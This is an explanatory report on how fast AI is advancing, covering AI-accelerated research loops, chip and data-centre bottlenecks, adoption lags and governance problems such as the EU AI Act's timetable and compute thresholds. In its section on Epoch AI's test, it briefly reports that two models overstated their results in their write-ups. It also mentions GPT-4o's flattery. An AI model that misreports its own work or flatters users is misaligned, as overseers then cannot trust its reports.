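The result depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to compute. If labour has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2- to 3-fold speed-up in software requires only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it requires 10 to 39 times as much. The result also depends on the estimate of the overall pace. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, and half of progress coming from software, the labour needed falls to about 3.2 times as much as before. None of these figures includes the allowance for harder ideas.

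Cotra finds some support in informal polls of Anthropic staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them. In 2025, Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced software developers less productive, although the models have improved greatly since then.

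Counting lines of code gives a lower estimate. Anthropic reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If coding made up half of the work and the same square-root rule applied, engineers would be about 2.8 times as productive. Even this may be too high, because it assumes that each line is worth as much as before, and AI may write longer programs.

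Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. But on her estimate, it took a tenfold increase in labour to double the pace of progress. For the acceleration to compound, better models would have to keep adding labour faster than the remaining ideas became harder to find.

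### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether that is happening. In their model, software improvements make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and the added effort produces further software improvements. They measure each link as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. With constant staff and compute, progress accelerates if:

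return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software > 1

If the product is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant exponential rate. If it is less than 1, growth slows.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both appear to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where multiplying software efficiency by *e* (about 2.72) adds 6.5 points, so doubling it adds about 4.5.

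They have almost no evidence about how much research effort increases as AI improves. Instead, they calculate that for progress to accelerate, each additional point on the index would have to increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

A rough estimate of the actual response comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16), or 1.09, which means 9% per point. In logarithmic terms this is 0.087, so the strength of the loop is:

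1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress wasn't sustaining its own acceleration over this period. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but the other inputs are also uncertain, and some changes to them raise the result. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 0.56 |
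| Labour makes up only half of research effort | 0.28 |
| Software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, an estimate for frontier-scale training that Cunningham and colleagues cite | 0.47 |
| Software efficiency grows 10-fold a year, Ho's best guess | 1.18 |

The loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in April and a twelvefold gain in October. If that increase is real, and Anthropic's models gained 7 points on the index in that time, as the industry usually does in half a year, then the loop's recent strength is about 1. However, the two surveys used different methods, and the estimate would be lower if Anthropic's models gained more than 7 points.

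The return to research may be changing too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software progress hasn't sped up to match, the return is below 1.

### Why an acceleration might not last

AI can speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI also improves the other process.

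Some improvements have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, its efficiency on that chip can at most double. AI is also likely to help most where researchers can check results with little computation, such as in making inference faster, and less with new model designs that take large experiments to test.

Progress could also accelerate on only a narrow range of tasks. The loop depends on AI getting better at AI research, which may not make it much better at medicine or law. Gains might then be rapid in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and much slower elsewhere.

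A company could get around some of these limits by spending the extra revenue from better models on compute and data. In principle, this economic loop could sustain an acceleration even if the research loop were too weak by itself. It would probably be slower, partly because new chip factories take years to build.

### The delay between generations

An improvement can't speed up research until researchers have a model that includes it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into the following equation:

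rate of progress = *b* × f(*x*) × e^Φ

Here *x* is AI capability, *b* is the ordinary productivity of research, and f(*x*) falls as the remaining improvements get harder. The boost from AI, Φ, depends on how capable AI was a time τ ago. This delay is a form of cycle time, the time the company takes to train, test and introduce a new model.

Burtsev then defines a reproduction number, much like the number epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

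R = χ × *a* / σ

The numerator combines *a*, how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, with χ, the share of that benefit that remains after review, testing and integration. The denominator, σ, is how much the same gain lowers productivity by using up easier improvements.

For example, suppose an improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 10%, the share of that benefit that survives (χ) is 60%, and harder problems lower productivity by 5%. R is then 0.6 × 10/5, or 1.2, and improvements reinforce themselves. If χ is only 40%, R is 0.8 and their effects fade. People can stay involved without making χ low, as long as they evaluate and use AI's contributions efficiently.

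When R is above 1, the delay limits how quickly the effects of an improvement can grow. Even if research itself is extremely fast, the shortest possible doubling time is:

doubling time = τ × ln 2 / ln R

With an R of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement can't double in less than about 23 months. With a delay of three months, the limit is about 11 months. A larger budget can bring a company closer to the limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher R can change that limit. Cycle time therefore matters more than it does for most manufactured products, because a shorter cycle also delivers better tools for the next one sooner.

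More staff or compute raises *b*, which speeds up progress without changing R. A company can therefore improve its models very quickly while its R is below 1, and may see no obvious change at first when R rises above 1. METR's finding that progress has doubled is not enough on its own to determine whether Anthropic's R is above 1.

R also falls as the available improvements run out. In Burtsev's example, capability starts at 0 and the limit of the current methods is 1, with:

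σ = 2/(1 − *x*)

σ rises from 2 at the start to 4 halfway to the limit and 8 three-quarters of the way there. If χ × *a* stayed at 5, R would fall from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.63, dropping below 1 at 60% of the way. A major discovery could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

Improvements that spread between companies can strengthen the loop. Suppose each unit of gain at one laboratory leads to a further 0.7 units there and 0.4 at a competitor, and vice versa. Each laboratory's own R is below 1, but the combined R is 1.1. Anthropic's redactions would weaken this effect if the redacted information is as useful to competitors as the company believes.

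Burtsev doesn't estimate R for any real company and presents his numerical scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues offer rough measurements but leave out the delay. Neither can show that acceleration has become self-sustaining, but both make clear that evidence of fast progress isn't enough to establish this.

### Evidence that the loop is still weak

Naam found that models did much worse on work inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks, and argues that the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. On the scale used by Cunningham and colleagues, where a loop with a strength of 1 sustains itself, that would be 0.1 to 0.2. Their main calculation gives 0.56, but this falls to 0.28 if labour makes up only half of research effort, which is not far from the top of Naam's range.

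At a strength of 0.2, each gain leads to another one-fifth its size, so the total is only 25% larger than the original gain. This doesn't rule out a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, because AI can provide a large amount of extra labour once without adding enough in each later generation to keep progress accelerating.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a more direct test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

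The test is good evidence that those models couldn't replace researchers in inventing a major new method, but weaker evidence about how much they help researchers. A researcher who chooses the ideas and uses AI to test ten of them in the time it once took to test one may make much faster progress, even if the AI never comes up with a good idea. The result is therefore consistent with METR's finding that AI mostly assists people at Anthropic. The test also covers only one task, and a model that fails to find one method might still find other improvements.

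Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at choosing what to try in research. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic was evaluating its own models, and choosing well at one point in a project is easier than planning all of it.

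### How far the Anthropic study should change forecasts

Forecasters had mostly expected a smaller acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, though his view on whether progress would then keep accelerating has changed less.

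Davidson thinks the strongest new evidence is how much research labour a moderate rise in capability added. He also thinks the study counts against the view that more labour is almost useless without more compute, since the pace of progress roughly doubled while compute growth didn't speed up. That follows only if labour caused most of the acceleration. If Anthropic gained mainly from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggests, the study is weaker evidence on whether labour needs more compute and stronger evidence that research effort still produces large gains.

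Compute could still become a bottleneck later. Researchers may first use their extra labour to run postponed experiments that need little compute, then find that the remaining ideas need large training runs. Some of the most important algorithmic gains have also grown with scale, so a company with constant compute might miss similar gains in future. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

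Davidson concludes that the question "still could go either way". Even without self-sustaining acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

Better data could narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A company could also record how much research productivity changes each time its staff switch to a new model. If the gain per index point kept rising across several releases while staff and compute growth stayed steady, the case for self-sustaining acceleration would be much stronger.

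## Where do hardware and slow adoption hold AI back?

AI software can change within weeks, but the chips, buildings and power plants it depends on take six months to five years to add. In late 2026, a shortage of computing capacity limits how much AI companies can sell and how many experiments they can run. Slow adoption limits AI's effect on the economy much more than it limits how fast models improve.

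### Three loops with different delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide the research feedback loop into three parts, each with its own delay:

- **Software.** AI improves algorithms, training data and post-training. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model.
- **Chip technology.** AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia. Bringing new technology into factories and making enough of the new chips takes many months.
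- **Chip production.** AI and robots make more chips, which eventually requires new chip factories, or *fabs*. Building one takes years.

A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but the first few chips add little to the existing stock. Nvidia's AI chip revenue has doubled about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year for new chips to match that stock. The new chips could make a difference sooner if developers reserved more of them for their largest training runs.

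Long delays also force builders to guess demand further ahead. Suppose demand for computing grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales measured in computing power. Demand would rise by about a quarter during three months of training, 6-fold during the two years it takes to build a data centre, and 39-fold during the four years it takes to build a fab. If a company built enough fabs for a 39-fold rise and demand grew only 10-fold, about three-quarters of the capacity would stand idle.

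Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, partly because AI companies can record their own staff's work and train on it. Chip engineers work for other firms and often pass on their knowledge in person, so there is less to train on. Chip production would come last because it needs capable robots.

### Chips, buildings and power

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait for more compute. The investment column gives the developer's total spending on compute when each constraint appears, not the price of the item.

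| What the developer needs | Total investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

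Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. In 2025, the trend pointed to a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

A long lead time doesn't by itself slow growth, because a company that orders a fab every year will get one every year after the initial wait. Growth does slow if investors want to see the returns from one project before they pay for the next, as Epoch AI assumes they will. Builders can also shorten lead times, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically took about two years.

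The largest developers' budgets don't yet show the predicted slowdown. The forecast started from growth of 2.2-fold a year in OpenAI's compute, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* now puts growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year, and Anthropic's is growing faster. However, growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026.

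An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of fast memory, and a process called advanced packaging joins them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from March, memory and packaging, but not logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. Making more logic dies therefore would not have produced many more finished chips. This resembles the model by McNerney and colleagues, in which the slowest component to improve holds back the whole product.

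Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better chips close some of the gap. In one year, total computing power grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which also uses Epoch AI's data, gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI treats a site as operational at the first sign that it is drawing power for computing, while the site may reach a gigawatt, the output of a large power plant, much later.

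Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year), and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year), according to Cottier (2026) in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*. The ratio of these rates suggests that computing per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year. Growth in computing capacity therefore depends heavily on power supply, since better chips provide only about 30% of it on a logarithmic scale. Cottier expects no site to be much larger than the current leader, Colossus 2, before the second half of 2027, although developers can still add capacity at other sites.

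### Opposition from neighbours

Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 US data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria, and Maine came within one House vote of passing a ban. The first quarter may have been a peak, because opposition affected 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

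On 3 November, voters in ten states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Residents worried about noise and about how much electricity, water and land the sites use. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of what a gigawatt site needs, and five others banned them outright. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

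These figures probably overstate the effect on total capacity, because they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, and a company that loses one site can look for another. Ohio's local bans stop new data centres but don't close the more than 200 already in the state. Statewide rules would be harder to avoid. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governor of Texas had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and that the state's incoming senator wants to end a tax break worth a projected $3.3 billion.

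### Research that needs physical experiments

Chip researchers have to make a sample and measure it, and AI can't speed up those steps as much as it speeds up thinking and writing code. For one round of research:

time per round = thinking time / speed-up from AI + experiment time

Suppose a software team spends 14 days thinking about an idea and one day testing it. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, each round takes 2.4 days instead of 15, and the team can do 152 rounds a year instead of 24. For a chip team that spends two weeks thinking and ten weeks making and testing a sample, the same speedup would shorten each round from 12 weeks to 10.2. The team would do about five rounds a year instead of four, and even instant thinking would barely increase that number.

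AI could still help by choosing better experiments or replacing some with simulations. Researchers can also run many experiments at once, though this requires more equipment, and they must still wait for one batch's results before using them to plan the next.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop in which a better system produced better data. AlphaZero needed only a few hours because losing a game does no harm, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that the cars were reasonably safe before they could drive more widely and collect more data.

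Research that relies on slow experiments can still have high returns. Davidson and colleagues report that each doubling of research on chips has historically produced about five doublings in performance per dollar, compared with their central estimate of 1.2 for software. The chip figure covers all research inputs, including laboratories and equipment, so increasing only the amount of thinking would achieve less. But if AI could supply much of the research, the feedback loop between AI and chip improvements might eventually contribute more than its slow start suggests.

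### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all physical work, they could build the factories that make more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the number of robots could then double in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought calls the work a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

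The estimate assumes today's machinery, plus cheap AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. One method is to calculate how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Forethought assumes that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, which shortens the doubling time to a year or less.

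The other method estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and twice as productively as an average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Savings on human labour then lower it to about one year.

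Both results depend heavily on guesses about AI's effect on productivity. Without the two- to fourfold boost, the first method gives two years, and according to one of the note's appendices, the first doubling would take "a few years". Early doublings would also add little to the economy because manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Reaching 10 million would take nearly seven doublings.

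Forethought uses learning curves from other industries to estimate how much growth would accelerate. If making twice as many robots makes them cheaper, the same resources can build the next batch faster. The table converts Forethought's figures into learning rates using the formula 1 − 2^(−1/*k*), where *k* is the number of doublings needed to halve the cost.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate |
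|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% |

Forethought concludes from these that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling in the number of robots took 12 months, the fourth would take six weeks at the low end of that range and about eight months at the high end. With the whole-economy figure, the fourth would take six months.

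The comparison mixes different kinds of experience. The figure for Moore's law matches the five doublings per doubling of research that Davidson and colleagues report, so it is apparently based on research effort rather than the number of chips produced. Measured by production, the learning rate for transistors was only 44%. Ordinary learning curves also exaggerate the effect of experience when part of the improvement comes with time, as it did in the wartime factories. Robot makers couldn't speed up that part by building more robots.

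Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar answer from more detailed data: US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, he cuts the doubling time to between four and eight months by assuming that producers would switch to cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other faster methods.

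Those rates describe an economy already made up of the right machines. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four years. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suggested that cutting-edge chip production might be the main bottleneck, though probably not a large enough one to prevent fast growth. Binder also says that current AI isn't close to doing all the cognitive work people do, and until it can, we can't infer much from these estimates about how fast anyone can build a fab.

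### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

Cities had generating stations by the early 1880s, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep machines close to it, and all the belts ran at the same speed.

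Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with electric motors that drove groups of machines through the old shafts. This changed little, because the building and the order of work stayed the same. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory around the flow of materials. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) found that electric power saved energy, but that its more important benefit was higher output from the same labour and capital.

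In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in US factories, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. Their share passed half about two decades later, and the large productivity gains came in the early 1920s. David attributed much of the delay to existing factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Managers also had to learn new ways to organise production and train workers.

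David drew the parallel between computers and electrification because economists in the 1980s were puzzled that computers hadn't raised productivity more. Some sceptics thought the two technologies had little in common. David answered them in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* with further evidence from the history of electrification.

The comparison explains why a useful technology may have little economic effect at first, but we can't use it to predict how long the delay will last for AI. The forty-year wait depended partly on how long factory buildings lasted. An office can adopt a chat model without remodeling, though it may still have to change who does each task, who checks the result and who is responsible for mistakes.

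### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI's economic effects will take decades. They separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from people deciding to use those products. Each stage can only go so fast, so a better model doesn't immediately change how a hospital or a bank works.

"AI as Normal Technology" draws its strongest examples from work where errors can do serious harm. It cites a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting outcomes such as crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, because simple models are easier to check. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether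 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly revealed the diagnosis it was meant to predict.

Surveys from late 2026 fit this argument reasonably well. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), about a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, although models had improved a great deal.

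Profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because competition may force firms to pass their savings on to customers if the whole industry uses AI to cut costs. McKinsey's share also counts small and large effects equally, so the total effect could have grown while the share stayed flat.

Consumers adopted generative AI much faster than personal computers. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users less than four years after its release in November 2022. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But computers were expensive, and many people who tried AI rarely used it. In August 2024, generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This share of working hours is a fairer comparison with the electric motor's share of factory power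 in 1899 than the number of people who have tried a chatbot.

Some groups have adopted AI quickly. Between April and August 2026, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% to 25%, according to Epoch AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some mathematicians may have become more willing to admit using it, but that probably doesn't account for all of a sixfold rise in four months. Mathematicians can start using a model without asking a manager, and can often check its work. OpenAI's researchers have also adopted coding agents quickly, and their spending on them has recently doubled about every month.

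Binder argues that capable AI would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, and that slow adoption would delay rapid growth by only a few years. The argument depends on whether AI can take over an existing job without the employer redesigning the work around it. Kapoor and Narayanan are very sceptical that current AI agents can. Epoch AI's tests support their scepticism for now, since no model met the standard Epoch expects of employees. But the evidence covers only the four years since ChatGPT's release, which is too short a period to distinguish a ten-year delay from a forty-year one.

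### Which limits could loosen?

Chip supply is the clearest limit now, because buyers want more computing power than manufacturers can deliver. Memory and packaging plants may catch up with demand before new chip factories do. Electricity and building sites will probably matter more as data centres grow, especially if states pass the moratoria on building them that some politicians want.

Hardware affects the capability of the most advanced models more directly than it affects the price of a given level of performance. Chip performance per dollar rises about 1.49-fold a year. If it stopped rising while everything else continued, a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI would shrink to about 9-fold. The indirect effect could be larger, because a chip shortage also limits how many experiments developers can run and how large their models can be.

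Faster computing won't do much to speed up research that depends on slow experiments, such as medical trials. These delays will probably outlast the current chip shortage, though better simulations could shorten some of them.

Slow adoption hasn't stopped AI companies from improving their models, because their own researchers are among the fastest adopters. It could still slow them by straining their finances. In August, Epoch AI judged from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But in June, it had projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building, and lenders will eventually want to see more businesses paying for AI.

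## What does the difference in tempo mean for governance?

AI's rapid improvement causes the most trouble for rules that depend on what the technology could do when legislators wrote them, such as a limit on training compute. General laws against fraud or negligence become outdated much more slowly. Governments can respond by making rules easier to revise, requiring developers to act as soon as they detect a problem, or slowing development. Other industries have tried most of these methods with mixed results, and there is little evidence yet about how well they work for advanced AI.

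### Acting too late or too early

The *pacing problem* is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. If the claim is right, regulators will apply outdated rules to some new products and have no rules for others. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) argues that this gap is forcing governments to rethink how they regulate many industries.

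Legislating earlier would help, but legislators would know less about what they were regulating. David Collingridge described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a society can easily change it but can't foresee its harms. Once the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, cities could easily have restricted cars in 1900, but few people then foresaw suburbs where residents would have to drive.

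Quick software updates make *Collingridge's dilemma* less severe for some AI products. After GPT-4o's flattery became obvious, OpenAI restored the previous version in about a day, so the model was still easy to change when the harm was visible. It is much harder to undo what people have built around a model, such as when a hospital has reorganised its staff around an AI system.

### Which laws go out of date?

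Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects that people who say the law can't keep up with technology rarely explain what keeping up would mean. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), she points out that most new technology needs no new law. Killing someone is murder whatever the weapon, and the same traffic rules apply to new cars and old ones.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, describes four kinds of legal problem that do follow technological change. AI could cause all of them:

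- **A need for special laws.** A government may want to ban apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images.
- **Uncertainty.** Courts may disagree about who is liable when an AI agent signs a bad contract.
- **Rules that cover too much or too little.** A licensing rule for financial advisers might miss a chat model that gives the same advice.
- **Obsolescence.** A rule that accepts a recorded voice as proof of identity makes little sense once software can imitate anyone's voice.

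Only the last of these is strictly a case of a law going out of date. A 13-fold fall in the price of answering a science question doesn't by itself make any law obsolete, and neither did the electric can opener, one of Bennett Moses's examples.

Cheaper AI can make a sound law harder to enforce. Suppose a police force can investigate 1,000 frauds a year, and AI helps criminals attempt 100,000. The police can then investigate only 1% of them. They need more capacity, perhaps including AI tools of their own, rather than a new definition of fraud.

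Legislators often try to keep laws from becoming obsolete by not naming particular technologies. Bennett Moses argues that the legal system also needs agencies, courts and law-reform bodies that can adjust the rules as technology changes, because even careful drafters can't foresee every new form of conduct.

### The European Union's timetable

The European Union's AI Act, which the EU describes as the first comprehensive law on AI, shows how long a large new law can take. The law's dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the parliament's researchers updated in October 2026.

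| Date | Stage of the AI Act | AI at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | OpenAI offers GPT-3 only to selected users |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text | OpenAI releases its first reasoning models two months later |
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices take effect | OpenAI has just released o3-mini |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models take effect | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
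| August 2026 | Most other rules take effect, and enforcement starts | GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the default for free ChatGPT users |
| December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses take effect, 16 months later than planned | – |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products take effect, a year later than planned | – |

The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, and its main rules for high-risk systems will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, in November 2022. The Commission's draft had focused on particular uses of AI, and legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

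The recent delays to the EU's high-risk rules had more to do with the EU's own preparations than with changes in AI. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards that companies could follow to show they complied with the rules. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. The EU postponed the rules in a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards weren't ready.

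If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, it will fall about 31-fold during the 16-month postponement. At the 1.7-fold rate that Zhu found across the whole market, it will only halve. A company that releases a flagship model every 55 days will release about nine in that time.

Despite these numbers, the high-risk rules may not be outdated when they take effect. They cover, among other things, software that ranks job applicants or scores exams. An applicant unfairly rejected by such software suffers the same harm whether the model dates from 2021 or 2027. The main drawback of the delay is that applicants go without protection for longer. Technical standards may become outdated sooner, because a test designed for one kind of model can miss the faults of another.

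In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the amendment for a different reason. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU gave itself more time without fixing this. If she is right, companies will face the same excessive demands in 2027 that they would have faced in 2026.

The EU can act faster when it makes smaller changes. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the legislators adopted it six or seven months later. They used it to add a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, that ban applies from December 2026.

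### A compute threshold that drifts

Some of the AI Act's duties depend on a numerical threshold that quickly becomes outdated. If a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, the EU presumes that the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

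Algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement halves every eight months, then after *t* months:

compute needed = 10^25 × 2^(−t/8)

After two years, the requirement has halved three times. A developer can then match the abilities of the original model with about 1.25 × 10^24 operations, an eighth of the threshold, and the presumption no longer applies. Halving every eight months equals 2.8-fold progress a year, which is close to several of the estimates for language models. The table shows how much the result depends on that rate.

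| Algorithmic progress per year | Operations needed after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 2.8-fold | 1.25 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^21 |

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model just reached 10^25 operations would be using 25 times as much two years later. The threshold can therefore apply to large models that are no longer near the frontier, even though it can miss smaller models that are capable.

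Lowering the training compute threshold to an eighth of its current level would cover the efficient models, but also weak models whose developers used compute inefficiently. A count of training compute also leaves out what small models gain from distillation.

Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas regulators can measure abilities only by testing a model that already exists. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law and can apply the systemic-risk rules to a model below it. Bennett Moses recommends this kind of flexibility, but it works only if officials review the threshold often enough.

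### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a medical device normally needs the regulator's permission for a significant change. This rule suits a pacemaker better than software that could improve every month. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts *predetermined change control plans*. In its application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they might bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again.

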